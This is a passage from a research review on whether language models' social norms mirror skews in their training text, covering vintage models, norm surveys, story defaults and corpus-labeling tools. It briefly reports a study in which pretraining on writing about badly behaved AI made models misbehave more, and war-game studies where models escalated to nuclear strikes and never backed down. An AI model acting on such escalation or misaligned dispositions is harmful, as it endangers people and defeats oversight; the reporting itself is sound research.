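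This makes TypewriterLM a promising model for studying old norms, though Luo and colleagues tested its knowledge, reasoning and understanding of words rather than its attitudes. Its corpus would also limit such a study, because 97.7% of it comes from books in Harvard's libraries. That is a much narrower range of publications than talkie's corpus, which also includes newspapers and magazines.

### Talkie and the oldest polls

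Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie's moral judgments with opinion polls as a side check in *Time Machine Experiments*, a study of whether talking to a vintage model would change what people today think of the past. They needed moral questions that made sense both in 1930 and now, so they turned to old surveys.

They started with about 420 candidate wordings, mostly from Gallup polls of the mid-1930s to 1969, and 44 questions from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. They rejected questions about facts, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, and questions about respondents' own behavior, such as whether they had been to church that week. From the 41 that remained, they chose twelve, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. Their subjects included contraception, the death penalty, spanking, interracial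 marriage and sex before marriage.

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence. In 1936, for example, Gallup had asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The researchers rewrote this as a sentence about such a woman "taking a paying job", ending in a blank. The model filled in a one-word judgment and then gave a reason. Because the answers varied, the researchers sampled each sentence 25 times and looked for the most common verdict. On spanking and euthanasia, talkie's answers were divided enough that the researchers recorded two positions.

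Small changes in wording affected the results. When the sentence began "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", talkie completed it as if it were about childbirth, so the team added the word "deliberately".

Talkie's usual verdict was on the same side as the oldest available poll for five of the eight Gallup questions, or five of seven without abortion. The researchers excluded abortion because the 1962 poll asked about a specific case, while the sentence Talkie judged was general. These counts are weak evidence of a match, because coin tosses would match at least five of eight polls 36% of the time and at least five of seven 23% of the time.

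Checking only whether talkie and the public majority are on the same side also reveals little about the size of any error. If 55% of the public approved of something and talkie approved in 24 of 25 samples, the two would count as agreeing. Comparing percentages would be a stricter test, but it would need care. The share of one model's samples that give a verdict isn't the same as the share of people who hold it, because the samples vary for reasons unrelated to differences between people.

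The polls also came later than talkie's text, which ends before Gallup began polling in 1935. Some of the questions in the comparison come from the 1960s. If talkie's answers differed from a 1969 poll, the model might misrepresent opinion in 1930, or public opinion might have changed by 1969.

### Why the match says little about people in 1930

Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the agreement as evidence about the model's "voice" and don't infer from it what people believed in 1930. They also give a reason that would apply even if polls from that year existed, which is that the surviving text overrepresents educated people with ties to institutions. Scanning, transcription errors and the training itself may add to the distortion. They describe a model like talkie as extending what people wrote and libraries kept.

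The researchers' choice of questions also limits the comparison. They picked contested moral subjects, and for the General Social Survey they favored questions on which opinion had changed most. Talkie and the modern model in the study, GPT-5.5, took opposite sides on ten of the twelve, but that rate can't be assumed to hold for moral questions in general. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers made it choose one.

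Some of talkie's answers aren't clearly moral judgments. It completed the sentence about marriage between people of different races with "unsuccessful", and gave as its reason that racial differences prevent harmony. This could be disapproval or a prediction about how such couples got on. A poll that asked whether people approved of these marriages would better distinguish the two.

The study also leaves unclear how much modern feedback affected the comparison. One appendix refers to the chatbot version of talkie as the one participants used, while another says the historical model had no instruction tuning and couldn't follow instructions. If the verdicts came from the base model, Claude's preferences can't have influenced them. If they came from the chatbot, post-training might explain some of the agreement or disagreement with the polls.

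The main experiment shows that talkie can change how people outside historical research see the past. The team randomly assigned 240 British and American adults to either talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants asked the model questions, then tried to predict its verdicts on four of the twelve subjects. Before and afterwards, they rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

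People apparently took talkie's answers as evidence about the past, although they had heard its views mainly on subjects where the past differs most from the present. The study can't show whether their new view of the past was more accurate. If talkie misstates the norms of 1930, people who talk with it could pick up the error. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of talkie's older text, since GPT-5.5 is a far more capable model and participants knew which kind of model they had. Yakura and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with talkie's web-trained twin.

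### Prejudice in a Polish model

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models from scratch on about 3.1 billion words of Polish text published from 1800 to 1918 and looked for one attitude, prejudice against national, ethnic and religious groups. Most of the documents are issues of newspapers and magazines, and a single library in Kraków supplied nearly four-fifths of the text. The models therefore probably reflect that library's holdings as well as Polish opinion.

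It was easy to prompt the models to write prejudiced text. When Kocur entered a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of them continued it as a newspaper column. One described the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other imitated a population study and invented contradictory statistics. This shows that the models had learned a way of writing about Jews, but because the prompt named the subject, the test doesn't show how often they would write that way otherwise.

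To estimate that, Kocur gave the largest model 2,577 openings from documents that mentioned no group. It brought up a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 of its continuations (12.4%). Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. With so few examples, the true rate among the 320 could plausibly be from about 3% to 24%. If the rate in the sample held for the rest, about 1% of all the continuations would contain prejudice of this kind.

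Five modern models judged a slightly earlier set of 301 continuations using the same written definition of prejudice, and the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. The results of any study in which one model grades another's attitudes, including the bestseller study, may therefore depend on which model does the grading, although deciding whether a CEO is a woman is usually easier than deciding whether a sentence is prejudiced.

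Kocur did not measure how often the original newspapers showed the same prejudice, so there is no way to tell whether the model exaggerated, softened or accurately reproduced the prejudice in its training text.

### Spelling as a test of proportions

The same project offers a more exact test of whether a model copies the proportions of its corpus. Before 1918, Polish publishers spelled words like "commission" in two ways, *komisya* and *komisja*, and each periodical mostly kept to one. Later publishers dropped the "y" form. These spellings are easy to count, and no judge has to interpret them.

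| | Share of "j" spellings with no examples | Share after four passages using only "y" |
|---|---|---|
| Kocur's largest model | 27% | 3% |
| Bielik, a modern Polish model | 96% | 45% |
| papuGaPT2, a modern Polish model | 99% | 77% |

In period text that Kocur had kept out of training, scored the same way, the "j" forms made up 33%. The model's 27% is well within the margin of error of that figure. When nothing indicated which periodical to imitate, the model used the two spellings in about the same proportions as its training text. When given four passages that used only "y", it switched almost completely to "y".

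This fits the theoretical argument that a clear cue in the prompt can largely override the proportions of the corpus. But the modern models, which had seen mainly the new spelling, switched only partly to the old one when given the same four passages. A header specifying the spelling of a 1905 newspaper hardly affected them. Cues work less well when the training text contains few examples of the style they call for.

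Social norms might follow the same pattern. A model trained on both sermons and divorce-court reports could switch between their views of marriage when it recognizes the source. If its corpus contained very few shop clerks' letters, telling it to answer as a shop clerk might have as little effect as the header did on spelling. The comparison is limited because spellings appear in the text thousands of times, while a reader often has to infer what a writer approves of.

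### Changing the kind of text

Experiments with dated text can't easily separate the effects of period and genre, because the mix of surviving documents also changes from period to period. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues at the National Library of Norway varied the kind of text instead. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), they trained Norwegian models with and without books and newspapers that publishers control, and tested fiction and nonfiction separately.

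Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models' performance on a range of language tasks, while adding fiction seemed to reduce it. Norwegian authors and publishers had a stake in the results, which the researchers hoped would inform a scheme for paying authors whose work helps to train AI. The experiment shows that genre can affect what a model learns even when all the texts are in one language. But it tested language skills rather than knowledge of social norms, so a model that summarizes articles worse after training on novels may still have learned more about how people react to a broken promise.

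If fiction lowers a model's scores on the skill tests, a developer who chooses the training mix by those scores will give novels less weight, even if they might have taught the model about social life.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026) measured how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's behavior. The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on corpora that contained different amounts of writing about AI systems behaving badly or well. Adding machine-written documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave badly more often in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of bad behavior from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

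This is the most direct evidence here that changing how much of one kind of text a model sees in pretraining can affect its behavior, and that the effect can survive post-training. It makes the strong form of the publishing hypothesis more plausible. But these documents described how AI systems act, and the models were AI systems answering questions about their own choices. A novel about a Boston woman who leaves her fiancé has no such direct connection to what an assistant does. The documents were also written for the purpose, with a much clearer message than most novels.

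### The comparison still needed

None of these experiments varied the genres or authors in a corpus while keeping the period fixed, and then compared the models' social norms with a survey from the same years. The bestseller study kept the genre fixed and changed the decade. Talkie and its twin differ in both genre and period. The Norwegian team changed the genre but tested skills rather than social norms, and Tice and colleagues tested conduct that no survey of the public could check.

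Such an experiment could use text from the past 20 years, a period for which there are many surveys. Researchers would take equal numbers of tokens from novels, newspapers and forums, and train models of the same size on different mixtures. They would need to train several models on each mixture, because two models trained on the same text can give somewhat different answers. Cleaning the texts to a similar standard would keep spelling mistakes or web addresses from affecting the results.

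The questions would need to separate kinds of norms. Researchers could ask each model whether breaking off an engagement was acceptable, how many people would approve and how often it happens. They could ask first with no context and then with a description of the person answering. If the model trained mostly on novels gave different answers only without the description, it would have learned to keep the genres separate. If its estimates of public opinion were also wrong, the choice of text would have distorted what it learned about people. Researchers could then give all the models the same post-training and repeat the questions to see how much of any difference remained.

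Underwood and colleagues describe an experiment on historical text that needs only one good model. A researcher would take pieces of advice from a conduct book of 1910 and measure the probability the model assigns to each one when the prompt places the writer in a different decade, country or genre. They mention that fiction may already have treated some officially disreputable behavior as normal. None of the models they tested represented the period well enough for this experiment.

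Copyright makes the historical version harder to check because text that anyone may copy in the United States currently ends with 1930, and Gallup's polls began in 1935. Under the current 95-year term, works from 1936, the year Gallup asked Americans about married women's jobs, will become free to use in January 2032. Builders of vintage models will then be able to use novels and newspapers from that year.

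## The norms of released models compared with surveys

Recent surveys make it possible to check the models people use by comparing a model's answers about a norm with those of a sample of people.

### 555 everyday situations

The best evidence against a serious distortion comes from a study of everyday manners in the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used a survey that paired 37 behaviors, such as laughing, kissing and reading, with 15 settings, such as a church, a bus and a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the 555 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per combination. The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating Americans would give, and averaged five estimates for each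 combination.

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants further from the average than the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings, compared with 91% for GPT-5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was therefore slightly better than GPT-4.5 at telling which situations people found more acceptable, although its estimates were further from the actual ratings.

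The comparison with individual people is less impressive than it looks, because people gave their own ratings while the models predicted the average. With about 40 ratings per situation, the typical standard error of 0.32 implies that ratings of a typical situation had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). If the ratings followed a bell curve, participants' ratings would be an average of about 1.6 points from the mean, even if they all knew the mean exactly. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard rather than a personal taste. They agree that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

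This objection doesn't affect the models' own errors, which are small for a ten-point scale. Part of the error comes from the survey, whose averages are uncertain by about a third of a point.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* discusses the possibility that models are this accurate because they combine what a very large number of people wrote, as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". The crowd would then be the people whose writing reached the corpus. If they judge a behavior, such as belching in church, the same way as everyone else, the model can be right about the public no matter how few people wrote the text.

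Manners may be an easy subject for this reason. The study also compared the models only with the average of all participants, so it wouldn't show whether a model matched one group better than another. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The recruiters balanced them by age, sex, education and politics, but people who rarely go online were probably missing from the survey as well as from the web.

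### Kissing at the movies

The models made some large errors, often the same ones. The table shows four of the situations that GPT-4.5 misjudged most. A positive number means the model rated the behavior as more acceptable than people did.

| Situation | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
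| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films show many kisses in movie theaters but seldom show how these affect the people sitting nearby. This would be an example of the publishing hypothesis, since a kiss advances a love story and a bystander's annoyance usually doesn't. The researchers didn't count such scenes, so their explanation is a guess.

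The error about reading in church probably has a different cause. Most people would think of reading hymns or scripture, but three of the models may have answered as if the question were about reading something like a novel. If so, they misinterpreted the question but may have been right about the norm. GPT-5 erred in the other direction.

Across all 555 situations, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. Some correlation would appear even if the models' own errors were unrelated, because the researchers compared all four models with the same survey averages, and any chance error in those averages becomes part of every model's measured error. By a rough calculation, this accounts for a correlation of only about 0.1. The rest could come from similar training text, similar post-training or a shared tendency to misread short descriptions.

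### Ninety societies

The same research group found that models did much worse when asked about differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with survey data from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviors in 10 situations on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

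All four models underestimated how much societies differ, on average putting the differences at 43% to 49% of their measured size. For example, if two societies' average ratings of flirting in some situation were 2 points apart, a typical model would put them about 1 point apart. After finding this with GPT-5, the researchers publicly registered a prediction of the same result for the other three models before testing them, and it held for each.

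The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behavior. For each situation, a model's estimates were compared with the survey averages across societies, and the mean correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model. The models were much better at identifying which behaviors people within a single society mind most, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 between their estimates and the ratings.

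Accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, compared with 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The survey asked some participants what a critic would object to in each behavior. All four models did better on behaviors that these participants called vulgar than on those they called inconsiderate or senseless.

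The models also exaggerated how strict people are. On average, their ratings were 0.19 to 0.64 points lower than the survey's, and they varied more between situations. This could happen if writers mention a behavior mainly when somebody objects to it. Post-training that rewards cautious answers could have the same effect.

The survey is an imperfect standard because its participants were not representative of their countries. On average, 70% of a society's sample were students. But when the researchers told GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the students' answers, about the same as before.

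Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify how norms had changed. An earlier survey had covered 120 of the situations in 26 of the societies between 2000 and 2003. They had each model estimate the ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude got the direction of change right for 46% to 52% of the situations, and Gemini did so for 65%. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56%. The two surveys had different participants, so some of the measured changes may not be real. Still, the shortage of mid-century books can't explain the models' errors, because the web contains plenty of text from both periods.

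### Does the supply of text explain the errors?

If models make errors about a society because their training data contains too little text from it, the errors should be smaller for societies that produce more text. The results appear at first to fit this explanation, because errors in all four models were smaller for societies with higher scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy. The correlations were between −0.52 and −0.77.

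Most of this pattern disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its survey ratings varied across situations. A model that predicts fairly typical norms for every society will make smaller errors about typical societies, even without any information specific to them. The adjustment isn't conclusive, because ratings varied more widely in more developed societies, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

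The regional results fit the supply explanation poorly. The researchers estimated how much of each society's departure from the worldwide average a model reproduced. GPT-5 reproduced 25% for both Western and African societies, 28% for Latin American ones and 38% for Asian ones. The other three models also scored highest on Asia, although text from Western countries makes up far more of the web. One possible reason is that Western societies depart less from the average, so chance errors in the survey would hide more of a model's accuracy on them.

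Results from a broader measure of morality fit the supply explanation better. PsyPost reported on a study in which models made massive errors about the moral values of non-Western populations, including on a dataset from 63 countries. Atari, one of the researchers, suggested that models may be more accurate about countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. Press censorship, however, could skew a corpus without any commercial motive.

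The strongest support for the supply explanation comes from kissing and flirting. Travel writers, clergy and journalists argue openly about affection in public, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest that models learned from such discussion how countries differ. Few people write about whether reading a newspaper bothers people more in one country than in another. If this is reporting bias, adding more text of the same kind might not help much. With only 15 behaviors, though, the pattern could have another cause.

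Asking only in English may also understate what models have learned. Asking about 16 societies in their own languages raised the average correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models differentiated the societies more strongly. The extra differences were not consistently more accurate. The surveys in Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the surveyed difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

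Even where too little text is the cause, the shortage may come from something other than publishing. Few people may write in the language, governments may restrict what they can say, or developers may discard the text, as the Olmo 3 team did when it removed non-English web pages.

### Knowing a norm and expressing it

In all these tests, a model estimates what other people think. It can do that accurately and still follow a different norm when it gives advice, tells a story or chooses an action.

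To see what models assume by default, Eriksson and colleagues asked them for ratings without naming a society. Three of the models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to the ones it gave for Australia, with the United States second. But the default answers were less like the ratings of real Americans, who ranked only between 4th and 24th closest when the researchers compared the answers with people's ratings in 90 societies.

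Questions about broader values have given similar results. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which OpenAI's models defaulted to self-expression values common in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The models came closer to other cultures' values when the prompt specified a cultural identity. The default could come from too much training text from those countries, or from the people whose feedback shaped the models.

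A model's answers to a questionnaire also may not reflect a stable view. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models' answers to opinion surveys changed with the wording and format of the question. In one study, the answers drifted toward random choice when the researchers shuffled the options. If a model tends to pick the first option, a survey that always lists "strongly agree" first will make it look opinionated.

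In other tests, the models themselves judge people's conduct. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* had 21 models assign a good or bad reputation to a person who had either helped or refused to help someone else. All but one of the models approved of helping someone with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing. Most people share this norm, so models would probably learn it even from a very skewed corpus.

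*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* proposes a test closer to ordinary use, in which researchers compare the solutions that people and models offer to a social dilemma in their own words. This could reveal differences that a questionnaire about public opinion would miss. For example, a model might correctly report that most Americans accept broken engagements and still advise every unhappy couple to see a counselor.

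### "Should" and "have to"

Models also use words of obligation less often than people do when writing fiction. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write stories from 150 prompts on a Reddit forum for short fiction, and compared each with a story a person had written from the same prompt. They counted seven words and phrases that mark duty or necessity, including "must", "should", "have to" and "need to". People used these 25.7 times per 10,000 words, GPT-4o 7.6 times and Claude 9.7 times.

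The difference also appeared in a collection of requests for personal advice and Reddit posts asking who was in the wrong in a quarrel. People used the expressions about 50 times per 10,000 words, while eleven models from seven organizations used them between 13 and 34 times. The gap varied by expression. Averaged over news-style narratives and answers to questions, models used "should" and "have to" less than people did, but "must" and "need to" slightly more. They also used "cannot" more often than "can't".

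Hart and colleagues think the main reason is that models learn largely from formal, edited prose. The models' rates fell within or below the range for books published since 1920, according to Google's word-frequency tables, while the Reddit writers' rate in fiction was above it. If this explanation is right, models have learned to discuss obligation more as people do in published writing than as they do in conversation. Commercial publishing could cause this skew in genre, but so could official documents and encyclopedias.

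The researchers argued that old books were not responsible. "Need to" was rare in books of the mid-20th century, so a model that averaged over a century of prose should underuse it, but ChatGPT used it more than people did when answering questions. This argument works only for some kinds of writing, because in essays on topics set for school students, GPT-4o used "need to" 0.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 7.7 for the students.

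One of the study's checks went against the formal-prose explanation. If models follow published prose, they should come closest to human rates for the expressions that have become more common in books. Across the seven expressions, the more an expression had risen in books since 1960, the less models tended to use it relative to people, but the relationship was weak and seven expressions are too few to settle the question.

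Post-training could explain much of the gap. Companies train assistants to be tactful, and a tactful reply to someone in a quarrel contains fewer statements like "you should apologize". Hart and colleagues point out that eleven separately developed models are unlikely to share one company's quirks. The models could still share methods that most companies use. Comparing base models with their finished versions would help separate the effects of post-training from those of the training text, but the study tested only finished models.

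An assistant that uses fewer of these words doesn't necessarily approve of more behavior. It can condemn someone for leaving a fiancé by writing "That was cruel", which contains none of the seven expressions. "Should" also doesn't always express duty, as in "the train should be here by noon".

### One plot for 236 countries

Stories show what a model writes when the prompt specifies little. Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. They asked only for a 1,500-word "potential" story of a given nationality, such as American or Norwegian.

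Most of the stories had the same plot. Someone who lives in or returns to a small town finds that the community has lost touch with its traditions, and revives it by organizing a festival or something similar. Twenty-three of the 50 American titles began with "The Last Train". The Norwegian stories added fjords and forest spirits to this plot, but Rettberg and Wigers note that the hero of the best-known Norwegian folktales leaves home to seek his fortune and never thinks of going back. Israeli and Palestinian characters settled conflicts by planting olive trees or painting murals.

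Romance was almost absent, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the publishing hypothesis, that a model reproduces genres in the same proportions as its corpus. Romance was the largest genre in BookCorpus, and Rettberg and Wigers believe that OpenAI's training data included self-published romance novels, although the company hasn't confirmed it. They observe that the American plot closely resembles that of a Hallmark channel television film without the love story. In a New York Times analysis of 424 of those films, 40% had a heroine who returned to her hometown.

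The researchers suspect that OpenAI's choices and the model itself both made the stories bland. OpenAI may have filtered violent text out of the corpus and trained the model to avoid hateful or sexual answers. A language model also tends to produce common patterns more than unusual ones, so 50 requests for a story can produce the most typical story 50 times rather than a fair sample. Unlike the spellings in Kocur's Polish model, a chatbot's default stories evidently don't have to match the proportions of its corpus.

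These stories are therefore weak evidence of what the model knows. A reader would learn almost nothing from them about how Americans view a broken engagement, but the model might answer correctly if someone asked it.

### War games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated conflicts in which eight copies of a model each governed an invented country for 14 turns. On each turn, the models chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models they tested showed some escalation, even in games that began without an attack, whereas people in similar exercises tend to be more cautious. The paper proposes that the models may escalate because of what scholars choose to write about.

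Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models had learned from research on international relations, most of which seems to analyze how conflicts escalate rather than how they calm down. This would be a form of reporting bias, because scholars have less to write about when a crisis does not lead to conflict. The researchers called for future experiments to test the idea. Two studies from 2026 examined how newer models behave in nuclear crises, but neither varied the training text, so the idea remains untested.

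The 2024 study shows how much post-training can matter. In games that began without a conflict, about 7% of the actions a base version of GPT-4 chose were nuclear, while the finished GPT-4 never chose a nuclear action. The pretraining text may well have taught the base model to escalate, but the model's choices may also partly reflect a failure to understand the game. Base models are bad at following instructions, and the researchers had to leave past actions out of the GPT-4 base model's prompts to make them fit.

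In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear-crisis games as the leaders of rival powers. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75%. The models and their training text were the same in both kinds of game, so the text alone can't explain how they behaved.

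Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of long games. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate in 58% of its answers. The studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that the models in Payne's games may have refused to back down partly because they were playing to defeat each other.

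The country, the language and the order of the options also affected the answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese rather than English. In the escalation scenarios, when only the order of the options changed, a model gave the same answer all five times in just 43% of cases.

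A model's choices in a game are poor evidence of how well it can estimate social norms. It might estimate public opinion on nuclear weapons very accurately and still use them in a game, as many human players do.

### Tracing an error to its cause

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that most Americans disapprove of breaking off an unhappy engagement. It may have learned from too many old novels, or from recent novels whose authors dwelt on weeping mothers and gossiping neighbors. Human raters may have rewarded cautious answers about relationships. The user may have mentioned a religious family, or asked in the language of a country where people do disapprove. Each of these would produce the same wrong answer, but only the two explanations involving novels have much to do with publishing.

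A comparison with a survey can't show whether a model's error comes from its training text, because models from different companies differ in their corpora, size and post-training all at once. An error that several models share is less likely to be a quirk of one company, but it could still come from either the text or the post-training, since many developers use the same web archive and reward similar qualities in an assistant. Some also train on text or feedback from another company's model, as the talkie team did with Claude, so an error can pass from one model to the next.

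Researchers can rule out some causes by changing one thing at a time. If an error disappears when they translate the question, the model had the relevant knowledge and the English wording failed to bring it out. If a base model gets a norm right and its finished version gets it wrong, post-training is the likely cause. But companies rarely give outsiders access to their base models. Even an error already present in the base model could have a cause other than publishing, such as the developer's filters.

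It is just as hard to explain why a model is right. GPT-4.5 may have estimated everyday manners well because its corpus was representative, because opposite errors canceled out, because it had learned to give fiction less weight, or because post-training corrected it. Its training data may also have included earlier research, since the survey of 555 situations extended a 1974 study, although that study could not have covered newer behaviors such as taking a selfie in church.

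## Finding and correcting the skew

A developer who suspects that a corpus misrepresents a norm can measure what the corpus contains, compare the result with an outside standard, and adjust the proportions of different kinds of text. Survey researchers routinely correct unrepresentative samples this way. A corpus is harder to correct because people don't always write what they think, and adjusting the proportions doesn't change what they wrote.

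### Labeling the documents

Any comparison needs labels for each document's genre, date, author and intended audience. Library catalogs supply some of these for books, but web pages rarely come with any. Wettig and colleagues therefore built WebOrganizer, an open-source tool that sorts web pages by topic and format, in four steps:

1. They drafted categories based on existing web directories and had a language model with 405 billion weights sort sample pages into them.
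2. They revised the categories that gave the model trouble. It was often unsure whether a page was a comment section or a discussion forum, so they merged the two.
3. They had a smaller, cheaper model label a million pages and the large model label another 80,000.
4. They trained a program with only 140 million weights to imitate these labels, and ran it on a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

The format labels are more useful than the topic labels for studying norms because they separate creative writing from news and tutorials. When Wettig and colleagues tried software that groups similar pages, the groups largely followed topic rather than format. But WebOrganizer doesn't label a page's date, author or audience, so researchers would have to add those. The team also warns that a short list of categories can hide important differences and that other lists would be equally valid.

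Labels made by software contain errors, often systematic ones. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel, 2026) gives an example based on 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers from 1920 whose genders are known. A program that guessed gender from names rarely labeled a man as a woman, but it failed to identify a third of the women. The gap between men's and women's pay calculated from its guesses was 0.713 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a true figure of 0.822.

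The remedy is to check a random sample by hand and subtract the program's average error. For a genre's share of a corpus, the calculation is:

corrected share = program's share overall − (program's share in the sample − true share in the sample)

Suppose a program labels 12% of a corpus as fiction. In the checked sample it labels 11% as fiction, but the true share is 15%. Adding the missing 4 percentage points to the corpus figure gives a corrected share of 16%. In the Stockholm example, a related method that used 326 hand-checked taxpayers gave a pay gap of 0.814, a more precise estimate than one based on the 326 alone. The sample has to be random, because a convenient one may contain different errors from the rest of the data.

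Hand-checking is especially important for old books. Johansen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label emotions in 200 paragraphs from 17th-century English books. It agreed with their labels 94% of the time on average, but that figure is high partly because most paragraphs lack any given emotion. On a measure that gives more weight to the rarer cases, it scored 0.69 out of 1, and only 0.60 for irony. A program that misses irony could label a satire of strict parents as approval of them. Even with perfect labels, we would learn nothing about books that never reached the corpus.

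### Comparing the shares with a standard

The best standard for checking a corpus of books is a complete bibliography, like the ones researchers used to find which novels of the 1830s are missing from digital libraries. Researchers search the corpus for every title in the bibliography, or a random sample of them, and compare the genres and authors of the titles they find with those in the full list. This shows whether the corpus represents what publishers issued. To learn whether it represents what people read, researchers need sales figures or, for a period when many readers borrowed their novels, library loan records. The two comparisons can give very different results, since a genre with many titles may have few readers.

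The web has no complete bibliography. Researchers can instead take a random sample of a corpus, measure the opinions in it and compare them with a model's. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for Olmo 3 and two older open models whose training data don't overlap. They used language models to label each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither, and to record whether it supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state. A corpus's score on a policy was:

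(documents in support − documents opposed) / (documents in support + documents opposed)

They then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 political statements. Each statement appeared in 72 combinations of wording and instructions, and the models answered each one 30 times. Across the eight policies, the corpus scores correlated with the models' answers at 0.88. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in the sample answers used for its first stage of post-training.

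The correlation doesn't show that the documents caused the models' answers. The three pretraining corpora had very similar scores, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between policies and can't show what would happen to a model trained on a corpus with different opinions. The researchers also didn't compare the ratios with a survey, so the ratios don't measure an error in representing the public.

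Labeling errors could affect the ratios too. In a test on news articles, the program labeled 14% of the neutral ones as left or right. It labeled only 6% of Olmo 3's pretraining documents that way, so it must make this mistake far less often on ordinary web pages. But nearly all the pages are neutral, so even a low error rate could account for a substantial part of the 6%. Checking a random sample by hand would show how much of the 6% is error.

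### Tracing an answer to its sources

If a model gives a doubtful answer about a norm, a developer may want to know which documents it came from. For Olmo models, anyone can look for matching text with a tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*. It works in five steps:

1. The software finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
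2. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, as well as passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and the answer.

The software searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds, which is fast enough to use during a conversation. But Liu and colleagues caution against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer. For example, if a model advises someone to end an engagement, a phrase in its reply might match a single forum post even if the model learned the attitude from thousands of novels.

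Word-for-word matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Longer passages broke up into short matches that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. The problem is probably worse when tracing social norms, because writers can express disapproval of a broken engagement in many ways.

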